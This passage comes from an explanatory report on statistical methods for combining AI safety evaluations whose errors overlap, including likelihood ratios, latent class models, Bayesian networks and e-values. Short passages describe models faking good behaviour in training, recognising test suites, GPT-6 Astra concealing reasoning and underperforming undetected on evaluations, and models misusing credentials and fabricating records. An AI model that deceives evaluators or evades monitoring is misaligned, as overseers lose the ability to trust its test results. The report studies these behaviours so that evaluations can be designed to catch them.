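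Dung and Mai considered seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

- developers are unwilling or unable to bear its cost;
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
- models learn early in training to fake good behaviour;
- AI systems collude;
- narrow training causes misbehaviour in many other areas;
- judging work is not much easier than doing it;
- good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

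They then judged which of these apply to each of seven techniques:

| Technique | Conditions that apply | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | 5 | 0 |
| Training on AI feedback | 6 | 0 |
| Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels | 6 | 0 |
| Debate between AI systems before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Changing a model's internal representations | 2 | 0 |
| Iterated amplification (people split hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems) | 2 | 0 |
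| Scientist AI (a system that explains and predicts but does not act) | 1 | 2 |

The first three techniques are the easiest to add to current training, but they share five weaknesses. Debate and changing internal representations share only one weakness, dangerous generalisation, which affects every technique except Scientist AI. Dung and Mai therefore favour research on combining debate with changing internal representations.

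The counts are a rough guide. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and don't estimate how likely each condition is. Two techniques with the same weakness won't necessarily fail together. Some of the judgments are also uncertain. In the table, they list iterated amplification as having no problem with faked good behaviour or collusion, but in the discussion they write that it may be prone to both.

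Dung and Mai left safety evaluations out of their analysis, but at least one of their conditions affects evaluations too. A model that learns early to fake good behaviour could defeat its alignment training and then pass the tests meant to check that training. Early deception would therefore make both danger and clean test results more likely.

### Whether varied methods help

OpenAI argues that different kinds of measurement provide stronger evidence together than any one alone. It combines fixed tests, observation of models in training and use, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour. In the example above, suppose the developer adds a sixth test that catches any dangerous model with probability 0.8, whether or not the model has recognised the suite. A clean result would lower the combined ratio from 0.30 to 0.06 and the probability of danger from 1.6% to 0.3%. If recognition of the suite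 defeated the new test half the time, the probability would fall only to 0.9%.

The best evidence for using varied methods comes from cases where one method exposed another's error. Hsu and Arnesen had to look at real use to discover that their evaluation understated how often models respect warnings. The evaluation was still somewhat useful, because models that did better on it also tended to do better in real use. Researchers found awareness in Mythos Preview's internal activity that its text did not reveal. According to Infobae, OpenAI's searching agents caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. These discoveries support using varied methods to the extent that the fixed tests would have missed them.

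More realistic tests can also weaken the common cause itself. Souly and colleagues mixed records of their institute's own use of Claude Code, a programming tool, with test runs on similar everyday tasks. The four models they studied could hardly tell the two apart better than chance. A test for sabotage is harder to disguise because it must include an opportunity for sabotage. OpenAI warns that a setting realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

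Different evaluation methods can still fail together. Many developers check a model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls this reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When told to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. A model with that ability and a reason to use it could pass both the behavioural test and the check on its reasoning. In OpenAI's other tests, however, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

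OpenAI widened its mix of assessors in November 2026 by signing agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it, and Goodfire will study the models' internal workings. The four organisations differ in methods and staff, which should make some of their errors less correlated. But they all depend on OpenAI for access to models, training data and monitoring systems, so a gap in what it provides could mislead them all.

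## Modelling dependence that can be estimated

A developer who suspects that several evaluations share errors can try to measure the overlap and correct the combined likelihood ratio. Some methods need many systems already known to be dangerous or harmless, while others need less data but rely more on assumptions.

### Counting joint results

The most direct method needs systems of known status that have all gone through every evaluation. Suppose there are $N_D$ dangerous systems and $N_H$ harmless ones. For each pattern of results r, the developer counts how many of each kind produced it:

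$$LR(r)=\frac{n_D(r)/N_D}{n_H(r)/N_H}$$

Estimating the likelihood ratio for a combination of results directly from how often that combination occurs requires no assumption about dependence. In the bowel-cancer data that Fanshawe and colleagues analysed, the likelihood ratio for two positives is (8/10) / (63/1,299), or 16.5. Multiplying the two tests' separate ratios, which treats the tests as independent, gives 85.

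Counting fails when a pattern is rare. None of the patients with cancer had a clean first test and a positive second one, so that pattern gets a ratio of 0, as if it ruled out cancer. A common fix is to add half a case to every count, which changes the ratio to 1.1. Ten yes-or-no evaluations can produce 1,024 patterns, and most would never occur among the dangerous systems a developer could collect.

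### Regression and adjusted likelihood ratios

Logistic regression uses the same kind of data but estimates far fewer numbers. It assumes that each positive result adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of danger, whatever the other results are. With $x_j$ equal to 1 for a positive result and 0 for a clean one:

$$\log(\text{odds of danger}) = a + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

With ten evaluations, the formula then has 11 numbers to estimate. A computer finds the values that make the known outcomes most probable. Because it fits all 11 together, each $b_j$ reflects what evaluation $j$ adds to the others. A result's adjusted likelihood ratio is the factor by which that result multiplies the odds in the fitted formula.

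In the running example with a correlation of 0.5, regression on the expected results of 1,000 systems gives an adjusted ratio of 3.7 for a positive result instead of 8, and 0.40 for a clean result instead of 0.22. At a prior of 5%, these adjusted ratios come close to the exact probabilities of danger:

| Results | Exact | Multiplying separate ratios | Multiplying adjusted ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
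| Two positives | 41% | 77% | 42% |
| One positive, one clean | 8.6% | 8.6% | 7.1% |
| Two clean | 0.73% | 0.26% | 0.82% |

The small remaining errors arise because a second positive adds less evidence than the first, but the formula counts both equally. Adding a term for each combination of results would remove the errors, but a regression with every such term is equivalent to the table of joint results.

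The constant a depends on how common danger is in the sample. If half the systems are positive controls, the formula assigns danger a prior probability of 50%. The developer must correct this by subtracting the sample log-odds of danger from a and adding the real prior log-odds.

Regression can use scores as well as yes-or-no results, but Fanshawe and colleagues point out that it generally needs results from every test for every participant, which serial testing does not provide. In a small sample, one evaluation might also flag all five positive controls and no harmless model, and its best-fitting coefficient would then be infinite.

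### Shrinking the sum

David Spiegelhalter and Robin Knill-Jones described a compromise in 1984, in work on computer-aided diagnosis of indigestion. They started from the separate log likelihood ratios and used regression to scale them down. The simplest version of the idea has one shrinkage factor, c:

$$\log(\text{posterior odds}) = \log(\text{prior odds}) + c\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log LR_i$$

The separate ratios can come from different studies, so only estimating c requires systems that went through every evaluation. When c is 1, the ratios are multiplied as usual. In the running example with a correlation of 0.5, c is 0.62. For ten normally distributed scores with the same correlation, the formula for the effective number of tests gives a c of 0.18.

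A single factor discounts every evaluation equally, even if only some of them overlap. In the earlier case of three evaluations, two always agree and the third is independent. A system that is positive only on the duplicated pair and a system that is positive only on the third evaluation each have an 8.6% probability of danger. No positive value of c gives both systems that probability. A separate factor for each evaluation would solve this, but estimating those factors requires as much data as ordinary regression.

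### When nobody knows the truth

Latent class models estimate accuracy and dependence without any systems of known status. They assume that each system belongs to one of two hidden classes, here dangerous and harmless. If a share π of systems is dangerous, the probability of a pattern of results is:

$$P(r)=\pi\,P(r\mid D)+(1-\pi)\,P(r\mid \text{not }D)$$

The model takes the number of systems with each pattern and estimates π and each test's sensitivity and specificity, from which likelihood ratios can be calculated.

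The basic model assumes conditional independence within each class. One way to relax this is to add covariances, as in the earlier table of joint probabilities for two tests. Another is a random effect, a hidden quantity u that varies between members of a class and affects several tests at once:

$$P(r_1,\dots,r_k\mid D)=\int \phi(u)\prod_{j=1}^{k}P(r_j\mid D,u)\,du$$

Here φ is the assumed distribution of u, usually a normal curve.

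*Modeling conditional dependence among multiple diagnostic tests* (Wang, Dendukuri and colleagues, 2017) compared these models using data from 749 children in South African hospitals with suspected tuberculosis. The children had five imperfect tests. Three checked the same sputum sample for the bacterium, so all three were likely to miss a child who carried few bacteria.

| Model | Children with tuberculosis | Sensitivity of bacterial culture |
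|---|---|---|
| Independence | 16.6% | 97% |
| Covariances, ignoring expert advice on which tests overlap | 19.2% | 79% |
| Covariances, following expert advice | 22.7% | 69% |
| Random effect for the amount of bacteria | 25.0% | 64% |

Under the independence model, agreement between the three sputum tests counts as evidence that they are accurate, so the model misses the children whom all three failed to detect. The data cannot confirm the random-effect model's assumptions about how the amount of bacteria varies and how it affects each test. Wang and colleagues warn that statistical criteria alone may not be enough to tell such models apart.

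In simulated data with three strongly dependent tests and a true disease rate of 40%, the independence model estimated 28% and the covariance model 39%. But modelling the wrong dependence can be worse than ignoring it. In a simulation with five tests, a model that included covariances between the wrong pairs of tests estimated the rate at 29%, while the independence model correctly estimated 40%.

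### One table, three explanations

A latent class model is identifiable if only one set of values for its unknowns fits the expected results. Two yes-or-no tests can give four patterns of results, whose shares add up to 1, so the data provide only three independent numbers. The independence model has five unknowns (π, two sensitivities and two specificities), and adding a covariance for each class brings the total to seven.

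Adding tests doesn't make the model identifiable if every kind of dependence is possible. Wang and colleagues count $2^{k+1}-1$ unknowns for k tests, while the data provide only $2^k-1$ numbers, so at least $2^k$ of the unknowns need information from elsewhere. Assuming that only some tests depend on each other can make the model identifiable, but this requires knowing which ones.

Suppose 1,000 systems of unknown status go through two evaluations. About 88 are positive on both, 47 only on the first, 47 only on the second, and 818 on neither. Each column below fits these results exactly, apart from rounding:

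| | Shared errors | Independent errors | Uninformative evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of systems that are dangerous | 5% | 13.7% | 5% |
| Sensitivity of each evaluation | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.135 |
| Specificity of each evaluation | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.865 |
| Correlation within both classes | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Danger after two positives | 41% | 99% | 5% |
| Danger after one positive | 8.6% | 47% | 5% |
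| Danger after two clean results | 0.73% | 0.67% | 5% |

The first column is the running example. In the last column, both evaluations respond to some shared quirk unrelated to danger. All three columns predict the same shares of results, so testing a million systems instead of a thousand would not help the developer choose between them.

Choosing among the three columns requires prior information. If the developer is sure that 5% of systems are dangerous, the middle column is impossible, since no two evaluations with independent errors could then produce so many joint positives. To distinguish the other two, the developer needs evidence about the evaluations' accuracy, such as results on positive controls.

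Assuming independence does not remove the need for priors. Joseph and Gyorkos (1996), in *Inferences for Likelihood Ratios in the Absence of a "Gold Standard"*, studied 162 Cambodian refugees who had a blood test and a stool test for a parasitic worm. They assumed the tests were conditionally independent but still based their priors on parasitologists' plausible ranges for each test's accuracy. The median estimate of the likelihood ratio for positive results on both tests was 23.9, with a 95% interval from 8.6 to 188.8.

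This interval does not include uncertainty about dependence. In *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) calculated correlations between blood and stool tests for the same parasite in Cambodian refugees of 0.18 among positive cases and 0.17 among negative ones. If each test had its median likelihood ratios from Joseph and Gyorkos, correlations of this size would roughly halve the combined ratio.

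Schoneberg and colleagues offer a method that doesn't use formal priors. It estimates the tests' accuracy while holding their dependence fixed, then re-estimates the dependence, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. In simulations it was more accurate than the Bayesian approach when the initial guesses about accuracy were wrong, but less precise when the assumed dependence was wrong. The user still has to supply suitable starting values for accuracy and dependence, so the method still relies on outside information.

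*Two imperfect tests*, a statistics tutorial, recommends allowing for dependence where possible, because independence is often impossible to demonstrate, even between tests that use very different biological processes. Allowing for dependence usually gives wider intervals, which better reflect the uncertainty.

### A network with a node for the common cause

A Bayesian network can represent a common cause directly. The developer draws arrows from danger and from the common cause to each evaluation, then supplies the probability of each result for every combination of the two. If the results are independent once both are known, then:

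$$P(r_1,\dots,r_k\mid D)=\sum_c P(c\mid D)\prod_{j=1}^{k}P(r_j\mid D,c)$$

Replacing D with "not D" in the same formula gives the denominator of the likelihood ratio. The earlier calculation for models that recognise tests used a small network of this kind.

Suppose that one grader model scores both evaluations and has a 10% chance of being too strict. A strict grader flags 55% of harmless systems on each evaluation, and a normal one flags 5%, so the overall specificity is still 0.9. Sensitivity is 0.8 either way. The ratio for two positives is then:

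$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.1\times0.55^2+0.9\times0.05^2}=19.7$$

With a prior of 5%, the probability of danger after two positive results is 51%. The results also raise the probability that the grader is strict from 10% to 51%. If the developer then tests the grader on transcripts with known answers, the probability of danger rises to 93% if the grader proves normal and falls to 10% if it proves strict. In this case, checking the grader is more useful than running another evaluation with it.

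Bayesian networks can combine measured rates with expert judgment, so they need less data than regression does. But the output doesn't show which inputs were guesses. If nobody thought to include a common cause of several indicators, the network will double count their evidence, just as multiplying their likelihood ratios would.

### When a second line of argument lowers confidence

Safety engineers often support a claim about software with two different arguments, hoping that one will hold if the other fails. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) uses a Bayesian network to study how much the second argument adds. The claim in its example is that a safety system fails less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed.

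One argument is that the system passed a long series of tests using an oracle, the means of deciding whether each output is correct. The other is that verification showed that the software matches its specification. A misunderstanding of what the system should do could make both the oracle and the specification wrong. Littlewood and Wright assumed, pessimistically, that a wrong oracle never reports a failure and that any system passes verification against a wrong specification.

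In one example, each argument alone left a 12% probability that the claim was false, and the two together left 4.5%. Multiplying the two 12% probabilities would have given 1.4%.

Overlap between errors in the oracle and errors in the specification can matter far more than this. In another example, where the specification had a 20% chance of being wrong, the doubt remaining after successful testing and verification was 0.02% if the oracle was right whenever the specification was wrong, but 9.8% if both were always wrong together.

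A second argument can even reduce confidence, although it would increase confidence if used alone:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.01% |
| Successful verification | 96.59% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.71% |

In this example, fewer than 1% of systems would pass verification against a correct specification, but every system passes against a wrong one. Passing verification therefore raises the probability that the specification is wrong, from 0.04% after testing alone to 3.7%. When the specification is wrong, the oracle nearly always is too, so the 10,006 clean tests provide no evidence. Littlewood and Wright add that a long run without failures raises the probability that the oracle is faulty.

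They take no position on whether this happens in practice and acknowledge that some of their numbers look unrealistic, such as the initial near-certainty that the specification is correct. They also could not find a case where adding successful tests to successful verification lowered confidence. An AI developer could guard against the problem by running positive controls with known flaws through the same oracle or grader. If it detects those flaws, its clean results are less likely to come from an inability to report failures.

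### Two hundred indicators of consciousness

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger network. It assesses whether AI systems are conscious rather than dangerous, but its indicators overlap in the same way. There are 206 of them, such as whether a system represents itself differently from others. They provide evidence about 20 broader features, such as self-modelling, mostly through 70 subfeatures. The features then provide evidence about consciousness under 13 views of what consciousness requires.

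Grouping indicators under a shared feature limits double counting. A feature that "strongly" supports consciousness and is "strongly demanding" (rare in systems that are not conscious) has a likelihood ratio of about 6.7. Any number of indicators of this feature can together multiply the odds of consciousness by at most about 6.7. Three indicators with that ratio, linked directly to consciousness and treated as independent, would multiply the odds by about 300.

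The model still assumes that indicators are independent once their shared parent is known, and that features are independent given consciousness. Shiller and colleagues call the assumption "unrealistic" and say the grouping only partly reduces the risk of double counting. They assumed independence to keep the calculation manageable, and because estimating correlations would have added many uncertain numbers. Grouping cannot correct for a cause that affects several features at once. For example, a language model trained on human writing might show signs of many human traits just because it imitates people.

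Starting from a prior of one in six, the model gives these results:

| System | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 28 | 85% |
| Chickens | 4.6 | 49% |
| Leading language models of 2024 | 0.43 | 8% |
| ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot | 0.05 | 0.6% |

Shiller and colleagues do not endorse these probabilities, mainly because they depend on an arbitrary prior. They tentatively endorse the comparisons between systems and the estimates of how strong the evidence is for each. But unmodelled dependence distorts the likelihood ratios, so changing the prior would not correct the distortion. The systems could also be ranked in the wrong order if the indicators overlap more for some systems than for others.

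### What AI developers could measure

A table of joint results for AI would have to rely on deliberately flawed models. Researchers could start with the 56 models in AuditBench and count how often two sets of tools both missed the flaw in the same model.

Even 56 positive controls provide limited information about dependence. In the running example, the number of controls missed by both evaluations would average 2.2 if their errors were independent and 6.7 if the correlation were 0.5. A developer who treated six or more joint misses as a sign of dependence would wrongly infer it 2.4% of the time when errors were independent, and would detect a correlation of 0.5 only 68% of the time. The real detection rate would be lower, because AuditBench's models share 14 behaviours and a few training methods, so they are not 56 independent cases.

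False positives should be easier to study, because ordinary models are more plentiful than positive controls. But some supposedly harmless models might have undetected flaws, and errors in the labels can change likelihood ratios a great deal. In a study of a blood test for heart attacks, Joseph and Gyorkos estimated a likelihood ratio of 1.58 for a positive result if the reference diagnosis was perfect, and 2.39 if it had 95% sensitivity and specificity.

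Latent class models don't need labelled cases, so a developer could apply them to results from hundreds of existing AI models. But the two hidden classes they find may not be "dangerous" and "harmless". They could be large and small models, or models the grader understands well and models it understands badly. Versions of the same model are also too alike to count as separate cases.

Planted flaws might also fail to reproduce the dependence between evaluations found in real dangerous models. If none of the positive controls can recognise when it is being tested, the evaluations could look independent on the controls but fail together on a real dangerous model. Developers could build some controls that recognise tests and behave well on them, then measure how often each evaluation still detects the flaw. They could use those rates directly in a network, but would still have to estimate how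 many real dangerous systems recognise tests.

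## Combining evidence when the dependence is unknown

A developer may know each evaluation's sensitivity and specificity but have no data on how often the evaluations err together. The individual rates still set bounds on the combined likelihood ratio, although the bounds are often wide. Some methods of combining results also guarantee a maximum false alarm rate, no matter how the errors overlap.

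### Fréchet bounds

Suppose that one event has probability a and another has probability b. The chance that both happen cannot be more than the smaller of the two. It also cannot be less than a + b − 1, because the chance that at least one happens cannot exceed 1:

$$\max(0,\,a+b-1)\;\le\; P(\text{both})\;\le\;\min(a,b)$$

Statisticians call these limits Fréchet bounds. In the running example, they imply that between 60% and 80% of dangerous systems test positive on both evaluations, and that at most 10% of harmless ones do. The likelihood ratio for two positives is therefore at least 0.6 / 0.1, or 6. It has no upper limit, because the two evaluations might never raise a false alarm about the same system. By the same reasoning, the ratio for two clean results is between 0 and 0.25.

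A single positive result has a likelihood ratio of 8, and a single clean result has a ratio of 0.22. The individual rates do not guarantee that a second agreeing result strengthens the first. Two positives could have a combined ratio as low as 6, in which case, with a prior of 5%, the second positive would lower the probability of danger from 29.6% to 24%. This would happen if the evaluations always raised false alarms about the same harmless systems but never missed the same dangerous one. That combination seems unlikely, but ruling out negative correlation raises the lower limit only to 6.4, which is still below 8.

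The guarantee gets worse as agreeing results accumulate:

| Evaluations that all agree | Lowest possible ratio, all positive | Highest possible ratio, all clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.40 |

With five evaluations, every dangerous system could test negative on exactly one. A system that tested positive on all five would then have to be harmless. This is unlikely, but the five sensitivities don't rule it out.

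Even one measurement of the overlap narrows the bounds. If a developer found that at most 5.5% of harmless systems trigger both evaluations, two positives would have a likelihood ratio of at least 0.6 / 0.055, or 10.9. The probability of danger would then be at least 36%.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, applies this approach to chains of AI agents that succeed only if every agent succeeds. If the agents in a chain of four succeed less than 75% of the time on average, the reliability guaranteed by their individual success rates alone is zero. The researchers therefore measured how often agents succeeded together, then used a computer to find the lowest reliability under any pattern of dependence consistent with the measurements, allowing for sampling error. The guaranteed reliability of a four-agent chain was 24.6%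 with ten measured quantities and 41.2% with fourteen.

A fitted model of the dependence can provably become less trustworthy as data accumulate. If the model is wrong in a way the measurements cannot reveal, more data narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value until it excludes the right one. Fréchet bounds avoid this because they make no assumption about the form of the dependence.

### Merging p-values

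Other methods start from a null hypothesis, the hypothesis that the evidence might count against. Suppose for now that the null is "this system is harmless". If that is true, a p-value has at most a 5% chance of being 0.05 or less, at most a 1% chance of being 0.01 or less, and so on. In the running example, a positive result has a p-value of 0.1 and a clean one has 1.

Fisher's method, which would have corrected the multiplied p-values in the de Berk case, requires independence. The Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest of K p-values by K, is valid under any dependence because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. For two evaluations that each flag 10% of harmless systems, this is the OR rule, which flags a system if either evaluation does and so flags at most 20% of harmless systems.

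Doubling the average p-value also works under any dependence. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, give an example of why the average needs doubling. If one p-value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the other is 1 minus the first, their average is always 0.5. A valid p-value can be 0.5 or less at most half the time, so the undoubled average is not valid.

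The harmonic mean of K p-values is K divided by the sum of their reciprocals, and it gives small p-values more weight. To be valid under any dependence, it needs a correction factor that grows with the number of tests. Using natural logarithms, Ramdas and Wang's factor is log K + log log K + 2, or about 5.1 for ten tests.

The Cauchy combination avoids such a large correction by assuming more. It converts each p-value, averages the converted values and converts the average back:

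$$T=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac12-p_i\right)\right],\qquad p=\tfrac12-\frac{\arctan T}{\pi}$$

If the null is true and the p-values are uniform, each converted value follows the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. An average of Cauchy values has the same distribution if the values are independent or identical, so the method is exact in these two extreme cases. Between these extremes, it is a good approximation for very small combined p-values if each pair of underlying test scores is jointly normal, but it can fail under other kinds of dependence. For small p-values, the method gives almost the same answer as the harmonic mean without the correction factor.

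The methods respond very differently to ten moderately low p-values and to one very low p-value among ten:

| Method | Ten p-values of 0.02 | One of 0.001, nine of 0.5 | Valid under any dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.20 | 0.010 | Yes |
| Twice the average | 0.04 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Harmonic mean, corrected | 0.10 | 0.050 | Yes |
| Cauchy combination | 0.02 | 0.010 | No |

A developer who expects one evaluation to be decisive should prefer Bonferroni, and one who expects many weak signs should prefer the average. The developer has to choose before seeing the results, because picking whichever method gives the lowest number would void the guarantee.

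The valid methods limit how often a developer raises a false alarm about harmless systems. Reading a merged p-value as the probability that a system is harmless would be the prosecutor's fallacy.

### E-values and the arithmetic mean

Ramdas and Wang show that all the best ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence convert them into another measure of evidence, the e-value, and average the results. An e-value is a non-negative number with an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Vovk and Wang (2020), in *E-values*, interpret it as the payout on a bet of 1 against the null. If the null is true, such bets do not make money on average, so a large payout is evidence against it. Because the payout is never negative and averages at most 1 under the null, it can be 20 or more at most 5% of the time if the null is true.

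The likelihood ratio of danger to harmlessness is an e-value against "harmless", provided that both hypotheses specify a probability for every result. Its expected value among harmless systems is:

$$\sum_r P(r\mid \text{not }D)\times\frac{P(r\mid D)}{P(r\mid \text{not }D)}=\sum_r P(r\mid D)=1$$

In the running example, a harmless system produces a ratio of 8 with probability 0.1 and 0.22 with probability 0.9, so its average ratio is 1. Vovk and Wang suggest judging e-values by a scale from the statistician Harold Jeffreys. On this scale, a value between 3.2 and 10 is substantial evidence and one above 100 is decisive.

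The product of two likelihood ratios from independent evaluations also has an expected value of 1. With a correlation of 0.5 among harmless systems, it does not:

| Results | Probability if harmless | Product of ratios | Average of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two positive | 0.055 | 64 | 8 |
| One positive, one clean | 0.09 | 1.78 | 4.11 |
| Two clean | 0.855 | 0.049 | 0.22 |
| Expected value | | 3.7 | 1 |

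A gambler who staked the winnings from the first evaluation on the second would nearly quadruple the money on average, even though every system was harmless. For a correlation of ρ, the expected product is 1 + 5.44ρ, so any positive correlation makes the product invalid. The average is valid whatever the dependence, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

Vovk and Wang proved that whenever a valid rule that treats all the tests alike gives a merged e-value above 1, the average is at least as large. For any rule that gives more than this, their proof constructs a case in which the rule fails. Suppose a rule merges two e-values of 8 into 13.1, the correct ratio at a correlation of 0.5. Two evaluations might both give 8 for the same one in eight harmless systems and 0 for the rest. Each would be a valid e-value, because its expected value is 1. But the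 merged value would average at least 13.1 / 8, or 1.64, which is above the limit of 1. When the e-values differ, the proof first assigns them to the tests in random order, so that every test has the same expected value.

Wang later extended the result to rules that treat tests differently from one another. Ramdas and Wang explain that every rule that cannot be improved is a weighted average of the e-values and the number 1. Weight on the number 1 is like money that the gambler keeps out of the bet. A developer can give more weight to a trusted evaluation, but has to set the weights without looking at the results.

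Some evaluations report only a p-value, which a developer can convert into an e-value before averaging. One of Vovk and Wang's formulas, 1 / (2√p), turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of 5. The reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value, but converting back this way loses a lot of evidence, since the e-value of 5 becomes a p-value of 0.2 rather than the original 0.01.

### When e-values may be multiplied

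Independent e-values can be multiplied, and so can dependent ones if each has an expected value of at most 1 under the null, given all the earlier ones. Vovk and Wang call such e-values sequential. They imagine a series of laboratories, each of which ensures that its result is a valid e-value whatever the previous laboratories found.

Running evaluations one after another is not enough to satisfy this condition. In the running example with a correlation of 0.5, the second evaluation flags 55% of the harmless systems that the first one flagged, so the second ratio has an expected value of 4.5 after a first positive. The developer could use the correct conditional ratio of 1.64, but would need to know the dependence to calculate it.

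Random sampling can meet the condition without such knowledge. Suppose the null is that a model gives harmful answers to at most 1% of a defined set of requests. If the developer draws each request at random from the set and starts a fresh session each time, earlier answers do not change the chance that the next one is harmful. The developer can then multiply the e-values from successive requests. But this null concerns the model's recorded failure rate, so if a shared grader is too strict, the developer may correctly reject the null and still be wrong to conclude that the model gives harmful answers to more than 1% of the requests.

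A gambler need not stake everything on each bet. If λₖ is the fraction of the money staked on the kth e-value, the merged value is:

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}\left(1-\lambda_k+\lambda_k e_k\right)$$

The fraction staked may depend on earlier results but not on the result of the current bet. In the running example, a gambler who stakes everything loses 78% of the money on a clean result, while one who stakes half loses 39%. Ramdas and Wang report that no merging rule valid for all sequential e-values can improve on rules of this form.

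The running total also remains valid no matter how the developer decides when to stop testing. If the null is true, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the developer can look at the results after every test and stop when they seem convincing. Doing this with an ordinary p-value would produce false alarms too often.

A developer who knows something about the dependence can combine averaging with multiplication. Suppose four evaluations are positive, each with an e-value of 8. Two share a grader, and the other two share an automatic scoring program. Averaging within each pair gives 8 per pair. If false alarms in one pair are independent of those in the other, multiplying the two averages gives a valid e-value of 64. Averaging all four would give only 8, and multiplying all four would give 4,096, which would be valid only if all four had independent errors.

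### Evidence for an alarm and evidence for safety

A large e-value against the null "this system is harmless" supports an alarm, but a small one does not prove safety, because the guarantee only limits how often harmless systems produce large values. To certify a system as safe with a guaranteed error rate, the developer needs evidence against the opposite null, "this system is dangerous".

For a single evaluation, the e-value against "dangerous" is the inverse of the likelihood ratio. A clean result gives 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5, and a positive one gives 0.1 / 0.8, or 0.125. The average can't exceed 4.5, however many results are clean. If the developer wanted to certify at most 5% of dangerous systems, it would require an e-value of 20, which evaluations like these could never provide without some knowledge of their dependence. With specificity still at 0.9, a single evaluation would need a sensitivity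 of at least 95.5% to reach 20.

Averaging can also produce evidence against both nulls at once. One positive and one clean result give an average of 4.1 against "harmless" and 2.3 against "dangerous". This can't happen with a true likelihood ratio, because the ratio against one hypothesis is the reciprocal of the ratio against the other.

Certification is also difficult because averaging, like other methods for unknown dependence, requires correct error rates for each evaluation. The e-value of 4.5 assumes a sensitivity of 0.8 for dangerous systems as a group. A guarantee for every kind of dangerous system would also have to cover those that always behave well under test, and a clean result could then have an e-value of at most 1.

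Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, consider settings of a trained AI system, such as how confident it must be before it acts without a human. For each setting, they use the cautious null hypothesis that its true risk exceeds a target, and they approve the setting only if the data reject this. The procedure can turn down safe settings, but it limits the chance of approving an unsafe one. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a similar principle for decisions about deployed AI systems, that nobody may treat an unresolved question as evidence of safety. He has not yet tested the proposal in practice.

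Who bears the burden of proof therefore depends on the null hypothesis. A regulator who must show that a system is dangerous before restricting it will restrict few harmless systems, but may let dangerous ones through when the tests are weak. If the developer must show that the system is safe, weak tests lead to delay instead.

### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian can object that neither guarantee answers the original question. To turn a prior into a probability of danger, the developer needs the likelihood ratio of all the results together, and an average of separate ratios is a different number:

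| Results | Average of ratios | Correct ratio at correlation 0.5 | Ratios allowed by Fréchet bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two positive | 8 | 13.1 | 6 or more |
| One positive, one clean | 4.1 | 1.78 | Any |
| Two clean | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0 to 0.25 |

The average is not always the cautious choice either. With a prior of 5%, someone who used 4.1 as the joint ratio after mixed results would put the probability of danger at 18%, when the correct figure is 8.6%.

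The average is the exact likelihood ratio for comparing a different hypothesis with the hypothesis that the system is harmless. Under this alternative, one evaluation, chosen at random, gives the kind of result it would give for a dangerous system. The other evaluations give the kind of results they would give for a harmless system with the same result on the chosen evaluation. Few people would describe danger this way, since a dangerous system usually affects the results of several evaluations.

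Averaging also wastes evidence when the evaluations are independent. Three independent positives have a joint ratio of 512, which raises a 5% prior to 96%, but the average of their individual ratios is still 8. If an alarm requires an e-value of 20, the developer could never raise one by averaging these yes-or-no results, even after a hundred positives. Evaluations that report detailed scores can do better if very high scores have ratios well above 20.

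A defender of e-values can reply that the Bayesian can't calculate the joint ratio either when the dependence is unknown. After two positives, the individual rates and a 5% prior allow any probability of danger from 24% upwards. The Bayesian could narrow this range by putting probabilities on the possible correlations. For two yes-or-no evaluations with the same correlation in both groups, only the expected correlation matters, so someone who thought 0, 0.5 and 1 equally likely would get the same 41% as someone certain of 0.5. This is reasonable if there are grounds for the expected value. But the answer falls from 77% to 30% as that value goes from 0 to 1, so a developer and a regulator could disagree widely without either making a mistake.

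The e-value's guarantee does not depend on such a judgment or on the prior, so people who disagree about how common danger is can still accept it. If each evaluation's own rates are correct, raising an alarm when the average likelihood ratio is at least 20 will flag at most 5% of harmless systems.

The two approaches can also work together. A developer could treat the whole procedure, from the evaluations to the alarm, as one test and measure how often it detects positive controls. If it detected 60% of them and the guarantee limited false alarms to 5%, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of at least 12, which would raise a 5% prior to at least about 39%. The developer would not need to model how the evaluations overlap, but the result would depend on how closely the positive controls resemble real dangerous systems.

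### Audits of AI systems

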